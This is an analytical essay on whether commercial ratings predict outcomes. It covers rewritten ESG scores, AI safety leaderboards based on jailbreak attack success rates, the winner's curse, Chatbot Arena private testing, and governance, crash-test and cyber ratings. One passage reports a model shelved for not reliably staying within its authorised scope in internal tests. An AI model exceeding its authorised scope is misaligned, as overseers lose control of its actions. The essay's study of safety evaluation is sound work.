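In April 2020, the financial data company Refinitiv introduced a new method for rating companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters and recalculated its past ratings with it. *Is History Repeating Itself?* (Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, 2021) compared a copy of the database from September 2018 with one from September 2020. Both copies covered the same companies for 2011–2017.

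The median overall score was 18% lower in the newer copy, and the median environmental score was 44% lower. One reason was that Refinitiv now gave companies zero, instead of 0.5, on some measures they did not report. The order also changed, with only 70% of the observations in the old top tenth remaining in the new one.

Berg and colleagues then tested whether the combined environmental and social score predicted stock returns:

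| | Original scores | Rewritten scores |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect on later returns | 0.001 | 0.031 |
| t-statistic | 0.06 | 2.43 |

With the rewritten scores, a company that scored one standard deviation above another had returns 0.94 percentage points a year higher, a statistically significant difference. An auditor with the original scores would have found no such relationship. No investor could have earned that difference by following the scores, because the rewritten versions did not exist at the time.

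The changes continued after the new method took effect. Between 9 February and 23 March 2021, 86% of the scores for 2011–2017 changed, although the underlying data had changed for only 6% of companies. Most of the changes came from the way Refinitiv combined the data. In March 2020, the company had told users that it would not alter scores more than three years old.

Berg and colleagues suggest a commercial motive, since investors pay for these ratings and want them to predict returns. In the rewritten data, companies that had performed well in a given year tended to receive higher environmental and social scores for that year. This suggests intent but does not establish it, because harsher treatment of missing disclosures could produce the same pattern if companies that disclosed more also had higher returns. According to Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?*,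 a Refinitiv spokesperson rejected the allegation of unannounced retroactive changes. Whatever the motive, an auditor with only the 2020 copy would have reached the wrong conclusion.

In January 2021, Refinitiv began selling point-in-time ESG data as a separate subscription. Berg and colleagues had been able to make their comparison because they had saved earlier copies themselves.

AI raters have good reason to change their tests, since developers may train their models to resist known attacks. In August 2025, CASI used an entirely new set of 10,000 prompts, and average scores fell by 12.5%. A rater can reasonably run new prompts on old models, as long as it publishes the results as a new series and leaves the original scores in place.

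### What AI leaderboards keep

A copy of F5 Labs' leaderboard page from 4 September 2026 has monthly tables going back to May 2025. Each table normally lists only ten models, so models often drop out. None of the nine models in the CASI table for August 2025 is in the table for August 2026.

A model can be missing from a table for reasons other than a fall in the ranking. F5's notes give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a CASI score of 98.43 in April 2026 and 98.15 in May. Those scores would have put it first in April and second in May, but it is in neither table. Claude Sonnet 5 led the July ARS table with 98.26 but is missing from the August table, where the tenth model scored 83.09. Either Sonnet 5 lost more than 15 points in a month or F5 left it out for some other reason. An auditor would need to know which, because only a large drop is a warning about the model.

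The February 2026 table, which matches April's, is not the original, because it is dated 3 February but includes two models released later. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February, according to *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, a page by the AI research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI dates GPT-5.4 to 5 March.

The original February scores would have been especially useful because GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini seem to have lost about 30 points on CASI and then recovered. In January, they scored 81.98 and 85.80, respectively. F5's April note puts the GPT-5 base and mini models in the low to mid 50s in February and the mid to high 80s in April. The February table no longer shows which models replaced them in the top ten. F5 Labs' February article, *AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than AI Security* (2026), has a line chart of the leading models over six months, which an auditor might use to recover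 part of the ranking.

A vendor may change a model without changing its name. In July 2026, F5 Labs (2026) gave xAI's Grok 4.3 a CASI score of 16.25. In August, F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* reported a score of 70.28. The apparent change in F5's test may explain part of this rise, but Grok gained 54 points, while no model in the top ten both months gained more than 16. Low-scoring models may have had more to gain from an easier test, or xAI may have changed the model or its system prompt. F5 had raised the second possibility in April, when an earlier model, Grok 4.20, scored far higher than Grok 3.

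The settings may also change. Between June and July, GPT-5.5's CASI score rose from 65.35 to 78.47. Its capability score rose from 38.4% to 50.4%, while those of the other models in both tables fell, and the cost F5 reported for it nearly tripled. More reasoning during the test could explain these changes, but so could a new version of the model. An auditor who assumed that both scores measured the same unchanged system might credit OpenAI with a safety improvement that came from a different setting.

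Other scores may be older than the tables they appear in. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an ARS score of exactly 87.34 in all twelve monthly tables from July 2025 to June 2026. F5 probably carried the figure forward without repeating the test, since new tests would likely have produced slightly different scores. An auditor therefore needs the date of the test as well as the date of the table.

0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings* is a live ranking of 26 models, based on attacks collected from security researchers. The page has no archive of earlier rankings, so an auditor would have to save copies regularly. The models also faced different numbers of attacks. GPT-5.4 failed 492 of 1,385, while Gemini 3.5 Flash failed 309 of 1,683. Without knowing which attacks each model faced and when, an auditor can't rule out that part of the difference between their scores comes from the test.

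A dated changelog is a simple way to keep a better record. Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026), which covers a leaderboard unrelated to safety, lists when the team added or archived each model. On 8 July, the team archived Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, and moved its tests to a new framework. Readers can therefore tell a retired model from one that fell in the ranking, and can see when the change of framework may have affected scores.

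### Models that never reach the public

Some models are missing from public records because they failed a safety test before release. In September 2026, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the test results were accurate, shelving the model prevented the incidents that would have confirmed them.

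This kind of filtering weakens the correlation between safety scores and later behaviour, even if the scores are good. The effect is called range restriction, because the released models have a narrower range of scores than all the models that developers tested. If r is the correlation among all tested models, the correlation among released models is:

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here u is the standard deviation of scores among the released models divided by the standard deviation among all tested models. If r is 0.6 and filtering halves the spread of scores, u is 0.5:

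r′ = 0.6 × 0.5 / √(1 − 0.36 + 0.36 × 0.25) = 0.3 / √0.73 ≈ 0.35

The formula is easier to understand in terms of variance. A correlation of 0.6 means that scores account for 0.6² = 36% of the variation in outcomes, and other factors for the remaining 64%. Halving the spread of scores divides their contribution by four, from 36 to 9, but leaves the other 64 unchanged. Scores now account for 9 / 73, or about 12%, of the remaining variation, so the correlation falls to the square root of that, about 0.35.

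If scores follow a bell curve, a developer that released only the best 27% or so of the models it tested would halve the spread of scores among released models. Releasing only the better half would reduce the correlation from 0.6 to about 0.41.

The lower correlation is also harder to detect. At the usual 5% threshold, an observed correlation of 0.6 is statistically significant with 12 models, but a correlation of 0.35 requires about 32. An audit of 20 released models could easily miss a relationship that would be obvious among all the models developers tested. The same problem affects anyone who uses only the top ten models from a leaderboard, since the lowest-rated models are missing.

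An auditor can reverse the formula to estimate the original correlation:

r = (r′ / u) / √(1 − r′² + r′² / u²)

With r′ = 0.35 and u = 0.5, this gives 0.6 again. However, the auditor needs the scores of the unreleased models to calculate u, and usually only the developer has them. The formula also assumes that the developer selected models by the score under audit, that outcomes change linearly with the score, and that the scatter in outcomes is the same at every score. Linearity may be the riskiest assumption for AI safety, because a model just below the release threshold might be slightly worse than the released ones or far more dangerous.

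## How choosing the best of many scores inflates rankings

A ranking can mislead even when it includes every model. Every safety score depends partly on luck, because a different set of prompts would have given a slightly different result. The model that comes first has often been lucky, so its score tends to be too high. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions for oil leases, which often went to the bidder who had most overestimated the oil in the ground.

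### Ten equally safe models

Suppose a rater sends 400 harmful requests to each of ten models. All ten have a true refusal rate of 95%, and their chance errors are independent. The standard error of each score is:

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 400) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points

If ten equally safe models each have a true score of 95%, and their measured scores vary independently around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, the highest score will be on average 1.54 standard deviations, or about 1.7 points, above the true score. The lowest will be about as far below it. The top model will therefore score about 96.7% and the bottom model about 93.3%, and a reader would conclude that the bottom model fails twice as often as the top one, although the two are equally safe.

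The overstatement grows slowly with the number of models and shrinks with the number of prompts:

| Equally safe models | Overstatement with 400 prompts | With 1,600 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |
| 10 | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 50 | 2.5 points | 1.2 points |
| 100 | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |

In practice, the models' errors are rarely independent. If all ten models face the same prompts, an unusually hard set lowers every score without changing their order. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the overstatement would fall from 1.7 points to 1.2. It is also smaller when the models' true scores differ, because the top rank then depends less on luck.

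### Correcting the top score

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the overstatement from the results themselves. Their method needs a table with a row for each task and a column for each model, and works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of tasks that is smaller than the full set, allowing repeats. From N tasks, Xu and colleagues draw m = N^0.9, which is 219 out of 400. Each draw takes the whole row, so every model faces the same tasks.
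2. Rank the models again on this sample.
3. Take the model that now comes first, and subtract its score on the full set from its score on the sample.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences and rescale the average, because scores on a smaller sample are noisier.

correction = √(m/N) × average of (winner's sample score − its full score)

The rater subtracts the correction from the top score. The same calculation gives a correction for second place, third place and so on.

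The samples have to be smaller than the full set because the full scores already contain luck. If the rater drew all 400 prompts each time, a model that was lucky the first time would keep too much of its lead, and the correction would be too small. For equally good models with bell-shaped errors, drawing m prompts from a set of N removes, on average, 1/√(1 + m/N) of the overstatement. In the example, drawing 219 prompts removes about 80% of the 1.7 points, and drawing all 400 removes about 71%.

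Very small samples can make the correction subtract too much, because they make real differences between models look like luck. In one simulation by Xu and colleagues, two models had true success rates of 50% and 60% on 500 tasks. The better model almost always scored higher, so its score was overstated by less than 0.01 points. The usual correction subtracted 0.18 points, and a version that drew only 41 tasks subtracted 0.82.

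Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks. The correction for first place ranged from 0.09 points, on a benchmark with 988 prompts, to 3.86 points, on one with 50. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests 173 AI systems on 500 software problems, the correction lowered the two tied leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the correction.

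The researchers checked the method by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half at random, 200 times. Each time, they ranked the models on one half, then scored the top model on the other half, where luck on the first half could not raise its score. The average error in the top model's score was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after it. These errors are larger than those on the full benchmarks because each half has fewer tasks.

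The results varied across benchmarks. On the 50-task benchmark with the largest correction, the method left 3.22 points of a 7.83-point error. On another 50-task benchmark, it turned an overstatement of 4.35 points into an understatement of 1.59. The correction estimates the average error reasonably well, but a rater should not treat a corrected score from a small test as exact.

### What carries over to safety

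All 14 benchmarks measure capabilities, such as fixing software, or how highly a judge model rates the answers, rather than safety. The winner's curse still applies to any safety score that averages results over a limited set of prompts, though the size of the effect may differ.

Safety scores are often close to 0% or 100%, where chance errors are smaller. With 400 prompts, the standard error is 2.5 points for a true rate of 50% and 1.1 points for a true rate of 95%. The overstatement therefore tends to be smaller in points too, but it can be large compared with the failure rate, which is what a buyer cares about. In the example, a model that fails on 5% of requests looks like one that fails on 3.3%.

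Small gaps near the top of a ranking may mean little. In Cisco's single-prompt test, Claude Opus 4.5's attack success rate was only 0.55 percentage points lower than GPT-5.4's. With 2,006 prompts per model and independent errors, the standard error of that gap is about 0.5 points, so chance could easily explain it.

Safety prompts also tend to come in related groups. A rater might combine ten jailbreaks with 40 harmful requests each, and a model that resists one jailbreak may resist it on nearly all 40. The test then provides much less information than 400 unrelated prompts would. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect on a customer-service benchmark with three types of problem. When they allowed for correlation between results of the same type, the correction for first place rose from 0.18 to 1.05 points, although three groups are too few for a precise estimate.

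The method also requires results for every model on every prompt. The XSTest responses that Stanford AIMS Lab lists would be suitable, but 0DIN's ranking would not, because its models were tested with different numbers of attacks. A rater that keeps its prompts private could still publish the table of passes and failures.

Luck can also make a model look less safe than it is. When a rater tries several attacks on a model and reports only the most successful one, the reported attack success rate tends to be too high.

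### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A developer that can test a model in private may choose which score to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines this practice on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into Arena scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

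The researchers collected 5,864 of these comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who their developers were. From the answers, they attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google. These counts are approximate because a model can misidentify its developer. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they tested privately.

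The researchers also simulated how much a developer gains by publishing only its best variant, but the paper gives inconsistent figures. Its list of findings puts the gain at about 100 points for ten variants, while the main text and appendix put it at about 50 points for 20 variants. The lower figure is closer to the paper's own formula:

gain ≈ √(σ_true² + σ_noise²) × √(2 ln N)

Here σ_true is the spread in true quality among the variants, σ_noise is the standard error of each score, and N is the number of variants. With 3,000 votes per variant, σ_noise is about 6.3 points. If σ_true is 20 points, as in an example from the appendix, the gain is about 51 points with 20 variants and about 45 with ten. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require a σ_true of about 46.

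Much of this gain may be real. With a σ_true of 20, differences in quality account for about 91% of the variation in scores, so the developer has mostly found a variant that users prefer. If all the variants were identical, choosing the best of 50 would add only about 18 points, all from luck.

Singh and colleagues then tried private testing on the real leaderboard. Several of them worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on it. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

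LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference between their scores was within normal statistical noise. This is correct, but it does not answer the objection, because a developer that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from that noise.

LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could submit as many private variants as capacity allowed, and that larger labs submitted more because they made more models. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, its operators said it was "a positive thing" if private testing helped developers suit users' preferences.

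That defence is partly convincing for a product meant to please users, but a model that does well on Arena may not do well on other tests. Private testing also gives developers more of the users' prompts, which they could use in training. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-style prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

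The operators have since tightened their rules. In September 2025, LMArena's policy was to list only generally available models, and it had begun to log changes to its method in public. By April 2026, the organisation, now called Arena, required developers to confirm in writing that a model tested before release was identical to the one they would release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. These rules tie the score to the released model, but a developer could still test 27 variants and release the one with the highest score without breaking them.

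Safety ratings could be inflated in the same way. A developer that privately ran a vendor's test on ten equally safe versions of a model and published the best result would gain the same 1.7 points as in the first example. The defence of private testing is also weaker here, because the version that does best may have learned only to resist the attacks in that test.

### Back-tests in finance

Investors face a similar problem with back-tests, which apply a trading rule to past prices to see what it would have earned. Someone who tries many rules and publishes only the best back-test will often seem to have found a profitable rule.

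Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu (2014) calculated in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that, with five years of data, the best of 45 unrelated and worthless trading rules will have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1 on average, which many investors would consider good. A worthless rule has a true ratio of 0, and the standard error over five years is about 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. The best of 45 draws is on average about 2.2 standard errors above the mean, which gives a ratio of 2.2 × 0.45 ≈ 1.

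In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014), Bailey and López de Prado proposed comparing the best back-test result with the best result that the same number of worthless trading rules would probably produce. This requires knowing how many rules were tried and how much their results varied, which a single published back-test doesn't show.

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) built an investment portfolio from each of 97 company characteristics that earlier studies had found to predict stock returns. Returns were 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication than in the original study periods, and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of statistical bias, including the choice of the best result among many. They attribute the further fall to investors who traded on the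 published findings.

An AI rater could overfit in the same way by trying many formulas for its safety score and keeping the one that best matches past incidents. In the earlier example of ten models and three incidents, a worthless ranking had about a 9% chance of doing as well as the rater's. If the rater tried ten unrelated, worthless formulas, the chance that at least one would do this well would be 62%. An auditor should therefore test the chosen formula only on incidents that happened after the rater chose it.

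### What a rater can publish

The simplest remedy is to publish the number of attempts for each model, counting every version and setting that the developer or rater tested, along with the scores they decided not to use. Singh and colleagues recommended that Chatbot Arena publish all scores permanently and limit private testing, for instance to three variants per developer at a time. A rater can also retest the winner on new prompts and publish the second score, which does not benefit from the luck that put the model first.

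Rank intervals show how firmly each model holds its place. Xu and colleagues obtain them from the same repeated samples as the correction. They record how often each model lands at each rank, then cut off up to 10% of the results at either end. These are their figures for the leading systems on SWE-bench Verified:

| Rank | Score | Corrected score | 80% rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (tied) | 79.2% | 78.3% | 1 to 6 |
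| 3 | 78.8% | 78.2% | 1 to 7 |
| 4 | 77.4% | 76.7% | 2 to 13 |
| 5–7 (tied) | 76.8% | 76.2% | 3 to 15 or 16 |

The third-place system came first in 26.4% of the samples, nearly as often as the two leaders (30.5% and 29.0%). After the correction, it trails them by only about 0.1 points.

A rater can also replace ranks with tiers. Xu and colleagues start with the top model and keep adding the next one down as long as all the intervals in the tier share at least one rank. On SWE-bench Verified, this method puts 13 of the 173 systems in the leading tier. A buyer could reasonably choose among those 13 by price or some other quality.

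The size of a tier depends on the rater's choices. With 99% intervals, the leading tier grows from 13 systems to 29. When Xu and colleagues allowed for correlation between results on problems from the same software project, that tier shrank to four. A rater should choose the method before seeing the results and publish it with the tiers. Tier boundaries also need care, because the last model in one tier and the first in the next may have almost the same interval.

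Using more prompts would make the ranking more precise, but halving the overstatement of the top score takes about four times as many prompts. In the example of ten equally safe models, a rater would need about 4,500 prompts instead of 400 to reduce the overstatement from 1.7 points to 0.5.

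## Ratings of qualities that can be checked only through proxies

Some commercial ratings describe qualities that, unlike fund returns or missed payments, nobody observes directly, such as how well a company's board oversees its managers. Auditors of these ratings, like auditors of AI safety ratings, have to check them against a proxy outcome. If the ratings match the proxy only weakly, the ratings may be inaccurate, or the proxy may be a poor measure of the quality.

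### Corporate governance

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, several firms built a business on rating corporate governance, the arrangements through which shareholders hold managers to account. Their claims were large. The Corporate Library claimed to have identified both companies' boards as likely to run into trouble well before the collapse. Evidence on later outcomes was scarce, and the raters had usually sponsored it. Daines, Gow and Larcker (2008), in *Rating the Ratings*, ran an independent test of four ratings:

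| Rater | Method | Scale | US companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) | 64 variables, weighted by their correlation with risk and past performance | 0–100 | 5,059 |
| GovernanceMetrics International (GMI) | Several hundred yes-or-no items | 1–10 | 1,565 |
| The Corporate Library | Analysts' judgement | A to F | 1,906 |
| Audit Integrity | Statistical signs of misreporting, mostly from company accounts | 0–100 | 6,714 |

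They took the ratings as of 31 December 2005 and followed the companies for up to two years. Two of the five outcomes they tracked were rare, bad events: 419 accounting restatements, in which a company corrects its earlier accounts, and 191 class-action lawsuits. The other three were return on assets, market value relative to assets, and stock returns adjusted for market-wide factors.

For the two rare events, they used logistic regression:

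log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × rating + controls

Here p is the probability of the event. Daines and colleagues scaled every rating to a standard deviation of 1, so b is comparable across raters. Each one-standard-deviation increase in a rating multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by e^b. For restatements, GMI's b was −0.404, and e^−0.404 ≈ 0.67, so a company one standard deviation higher on GMI's scale had 33% lower odds of a restatement. The controls included company size for both restatements and lawsuits, debt for restatements, and share-price volatility for lawsuits.

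These are the changes in odds for each standard deviation, with an asterisk for results that were statistically significant at the 5% level:

| | Restatement, with controls | Lawsuit, no controls | Lawsuit, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Integrity | −27%* | −32%* | −33%* |
| GMI | −33%* | −12% | −27%* |
| The Corporate Library | −4% | −18%* | −14% |
| ISS | −8% | +46%* | +1% |

Bandler and Burke (2008) reported in Fortune, in *Who's watching the watchdogs?*, that ISS's top-ranked companies faced more class actions than its lowest-ranked ones. The difference disappeared when Daines and colleagues controlled for size, volatility and similar factors, so the top-ranked companies were probably of a kind that attracts lawsuits anyway.

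A statistically significant effect may still be of little practical use. Daines and colleagues checked this for GMI's rating, the best predictor of restatements, on 1,489 companies, 108 of which had one. They flagged every company whose estimated risk was above 10%:

| Model | Restatements caught | False alarms | Companies classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls only | 11 | 87 | 87.6% |
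| Controls and GMI's rating | 28 | 212 | 80.4% |
| Flag no company | 0 | 0 | 92.7% |

As with the Brier score, the last column is a poor guide because restatements are rare. Adding the rating caught 17 more restatements but raised 125 more false alarms. An investor would benefit only if missing a restatement cost more than about seven times as much as a false alarm. About 12% of the companies the model flagged with the rating had a restatement, compared with 11% of those it flagged without it, so the rating mostly made the list longer. Daines and colleagues fitted and tested the model on the same companies, so it would probably do worse on new data.

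Audit Integrity's rating did best overall. The worst-rated tenth of companies trailed the market factors by 0.86% a month over the next 21 months, while the best-rated tenth beat them by only 0.21%. Like Morningstar's stars, the rating was better at identifying poor performers than good ones. However, it relies mainly on accounting data, so its success is weak evidence that anyone can measure governance.

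Stanford GSB's *How Good Are Commercial Corporate Governance Ratings?* (2009) reports statistically significant links between ratings and outcomes for three of the four firms tested. Audit Integrity's ratings were linked to four of the five outcomes, GMI's and The Corporate Library's to two each, and ISS's to none. Chance alone would produce about one significant link in 20 tests, so eight suggest that some of the ratings contained information. In the journal version, Daines, Gow and Larcker (2010) concluded that the ratings did not predict outcomes precisely or strongly enough to support the "bold claims" of most of the firms. That is a fair criticism of the firms' marketing, but it does not mean that all four ratings were worthless.

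### The raters' reply

Howard Sherman, GMI's chief executive, objected in Governance Intelligence's *Much ado about nothing* (2008) that the study tested too short a period and covered only about a third of the companies GMI rated. The period was short, but the missing companies matter less, since GMI rated companies worldwide and the study was about US ones. Larcker replied that the other raters had refused to take part and that he had not asked GMI because it had turned him down before.

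Rich Leggett, who ran the governance business at ISS's parent company, RiskMetrics, said that the ISS score "was not designed to be a predictive tool". That is hard to reconcile with ISS's claim on its own website that its ratings could have helped some investment managers avoid huge losses in the Enron era. When a rater advertises its ratings as predictive, auditors have good reason to test the predictions.

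The Corporate Library's chief analyst and research director replied on The D&O Diary (2008), a blog about liability insurance for company directors, that the study had found their rating had a significant ability to predict restatements. That claim appears in the study's introduction, but in the detailed results only a sub-score for accounting, not the overall grade, predicted restatements.

Firms that rate corporate governance have disagreed sharply. Pfizer got a perfect 100 from ISS and a D from The Corporate Library. Among four ratings, those of ISS and GMI had a correlation of 0.48, but none of the other five pairs exceeded 0.08. The Corporate Library argued that it looked for weaknesses that clients should avoid, while ISS and GMI measured companies against standards of good governance. If so, the low correlations do not show that any of the ratings is inaccurate, but buyers cannot treat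 them as four measurements of the same quality.

RiskMetrics dropped the ISS score in February 2010. It replaced the single score with ratings in four categories and stopped giving extra credit to companies whose directors took ISS courses, according to Kellogg Insight's *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance* (2010).

### Environmental and social ratings

Pollution is easier to measure than governance. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2007) tested the ratings of KLD, then one of the most influential raters of social responsibility. KLD marked companies yes or no on seven environmental strengths, such as pollution prevention, and seven concerns, such as hazardous waste. The sample covered 588 US companies between 1991 and 2003.

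The outcomes came from US regulators' records of toxic emissions, penalties, major spills, and refused permits or forced shutdowns. Chatterji and colleagues compared each year's ratings with penalties and spills two years later. For emissions they used the same year as the rating, because those figures only became public two years afterwards. They allowed for industry, year and company size, then added the company's own earlier results as a further control. The table shows the effect of one additional concern:

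| Outcome | Sample average | With one more concern | Also allowing for earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic emissions | | nearly triple | 33% higher |
| Value of penalties | $2,040 | 69% higher | 50% higher |
| Penalties per year | 1.06 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Chance of a major spill | 14.0% | 16.6% | 16.1% |

KLD's ratings of concerns therefore added some information beyond past results. Its ratings of strengths, taken together, did not predict any of the outcomes. Even the companies that KLD praised for pollution prevention did not have significantly better records later.

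Chatterji and colleagues also compared KLD's ratings with a naive forecast based on past emissions. A model with the ratings, company size, industry and year explained 74.5% of the variation in emissions. Replacing the ratings with the company's emissions in the previous two years raised this to 83.1%, and using both gave 83.2%, so the ratings would have added almost nothing for an investor who had the emissions data. The comparison slightly favored past emissions, because the previous year's figures were not yet public when KLD issued its ratings. But emissions change slowly, so older figures would probably have done nearly as well.

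KLD was also better at spotting large polluters than it was at spotting companies that polluted heavily for their size. It had flagged 81% of the companies in the top 3% for total emissions, but only 53% of those in the top 3% for emissions per dollar of sales.

The proxy data cover only US facilities, so a company that moved its most polluting work abroad would appear to improve. Refused permits and shutdowns were absent from 98% of the yearly company records, and KLD's overall scores did not predict them. The results may not apply to KLD's other categories. *Effectiveness of the KLD Social Ratings as a Measure of Workforce Diversity and Corporate Governance* reports that KLD's ratings did predict later performance on diversity and governance.

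A rating may also change the outcome it is supposed to predict. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) examined how companies responded to KLD's first ratings in the early 1990s and found that favourable ratings led companies to do worse afterwards. An auditor who saw good ratings followed by poor results might conclude that the ratings were inaccurate, even if they had been correct when KLD issued them.

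### Why the raters disagree

KLD is one of many firms that publish ESG ratings. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compares six such firms' 2014 ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of firms ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The paper reports a correlation of 0.99 between credit ratings from different agencies.

These figures limit how accurate the ratings can be. If two equally accurate ratings are meant to measure the same quality and their errors are independent, the correlation between them is the square of each one's correlation with that quality. A correlation of 0.54 between the ratings therefore implies that each has a correlation of √0.54 ≈ 0.73 with the quality. For two governance ratings with a correlation of 0.08, the same calculation gives only 0.28.

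To find out where the disagreement came from, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices. They averaged each rater's indicators within a category, then used regression to estimate how much weight the rater gave to each category. They could then separate three sources of disagreement:

| Source | Example | Share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
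| Measurement | One rater judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
| Scope | One rater includes lobbying and another leaves it out | 38% |
| Weight | One rater gives labour practices more weight than another does | 6% |

Agreeing on weights would therefore achieve little. Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which a rater that gives a company a good score in one category tends to give it good scores in the others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after they allowed for the company and the category. An analyst's general impression of a company may influence judgements that should be separate.

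Berg (2025) argues that ESG ratings will continue to diverge because, unlike credit ratings, they have no single measurable outcome. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) maintain that ESG scores contain some information despite the noise, especially in their relationship with stock returns.

### Crash-test ratings

Car safety ratings have a much better proxy. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit funded by car insurers, crashes new cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In the frontal test that IIHS introduced in 1995, the driver's side of the car hits a deformable barrier at 40 mph. The ratings describe how well a car protects people in a crash, and an auditor can compare them with deaths on the road.

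Comparing ratings with real-world outcomes requires a suitable denominator. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) used driver deaths per registered vehicle. Cars rated good generally had lower death rates than cars rated poor, but the rates for cars with middle ratings were not always between the two.

Driver deaths per registered car depend partly on mileage. Suppose 100,000 cars of each of two models are registered, and owners of the first model drive twice as far. The first model has 2,000 crashes and 20 driver deaths, and the second has 1,000 crashes and 10 driver deaths. The first has twice as many driver deaths per registered car, but 1% of crashes kill the driver in both models. Dividing deaths by crashes largely removes the effect of mileage and separates how well a car protects its driver from how often it crashes.

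*IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* divides driver deaths by police-recorded crashes. Its logistic regression also adjusts for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash. Weight matters because a heavy car tends to protect its own driver in a collision with a lighter one. IIHS's *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011) makes similar adjustments for driver and vehicle. It includes only vehicles with side airbags, so the airbags alone cannot explain the lower death risk in vehicles with good ratings.

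| Test | Deaths counted | Good, compared with poor | Acceptable, compared with poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side impact | Drivers in left-side crashes | 70% lower risk | 64% lower risk |
| Small overlap | Drivers in frontal crashes | 12% lower risk | 11% lower risk |

Part of the gap between the two tests may come from the choice of proxy. In the small-overlap test, only a quarter of the car's width hits the barrier, but the study counted deaths in all frontal crashes. If small-overlap crashes caused a quarter of those deaths, and a good design halved that quarter without affecting the rest, the total would fall by 12.5%. A rating can be very informative about one danger but only weakly related to a broad count of harm.

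IIHS ran these analyses itself, although the data on deaths come from national databases that outsiders can also use. Cautious people may also be more likely to buy well-rated cars and to crash at lower speeds, and adjusting for age and sex would not fully account for this.

A rating also becomes less informative when nearly every product does well on it. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) explains that the institute added the small-overlap test in 2012 because virtually every vehicle was earning a good rating in the older frontal test, yet fatal frontal crashes still occurred. This is an extreme case of range restriction, in which ratings vary so little that an auditor can hardly test whether they predict real-world safety.

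### Cybersecurity ratings

Security-rating firms grade companies from the outside, for example by scanning their public servers for outdated software. A data breach is the obvious proxy outcome, but a company can report a breach only after discovering it:

reported rate = true rate × share of breaches discovered and reported

The companies with the best security may also be the best at noticing breaches. In this invented example, each group has 100 companies:

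| | Well rated | Poorly rated |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with a breach | 10 | 20 |
| Share discovered and reported | 90% | 45% |
| Reported breaches | 9 | 9 |

The poorly rated companies have twice as many breaches, but an auditor would conclude that the rating has no predictive value. Daines and colleagues raise the same problem with restatements, because a company with very weak governance may never discover that its accounts are wrong.

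The error can also favour the rater. If an insurer required poorly rated companies to undergo forensic checks, those companies would report more of their breaches, and the rating would seem to predict breaches better than it does. A rater that pays for the study could also choose which breaches count or leave an unfavourable result unpublished.

### Conditions for a usable proxy

Someone other than the rater should record the outcome. Police and national databases, for example, record road deaths independently of IIHS's car ratings. AI incidents only partly meet this condition, because outsiders notice some of them, but the developer usually holds the conversation logs and may also have published the rating. A security vendor that learns of incidents through its own customers has a similar conflict of interest.

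The auditor also needs to know how many people, cars or conversations were exposed to the risk. Suppose one model has ten incidents in a billion conversations and another has two in ten million. The first has five times as many incidents, but the second's rate is 20 times as high. Incident counts alone would therefore tend to make popular models look dangerous. But developers rarely publish usage figures for each model, and nobody can count all the uses of an open-weight model that people run on their own computers.

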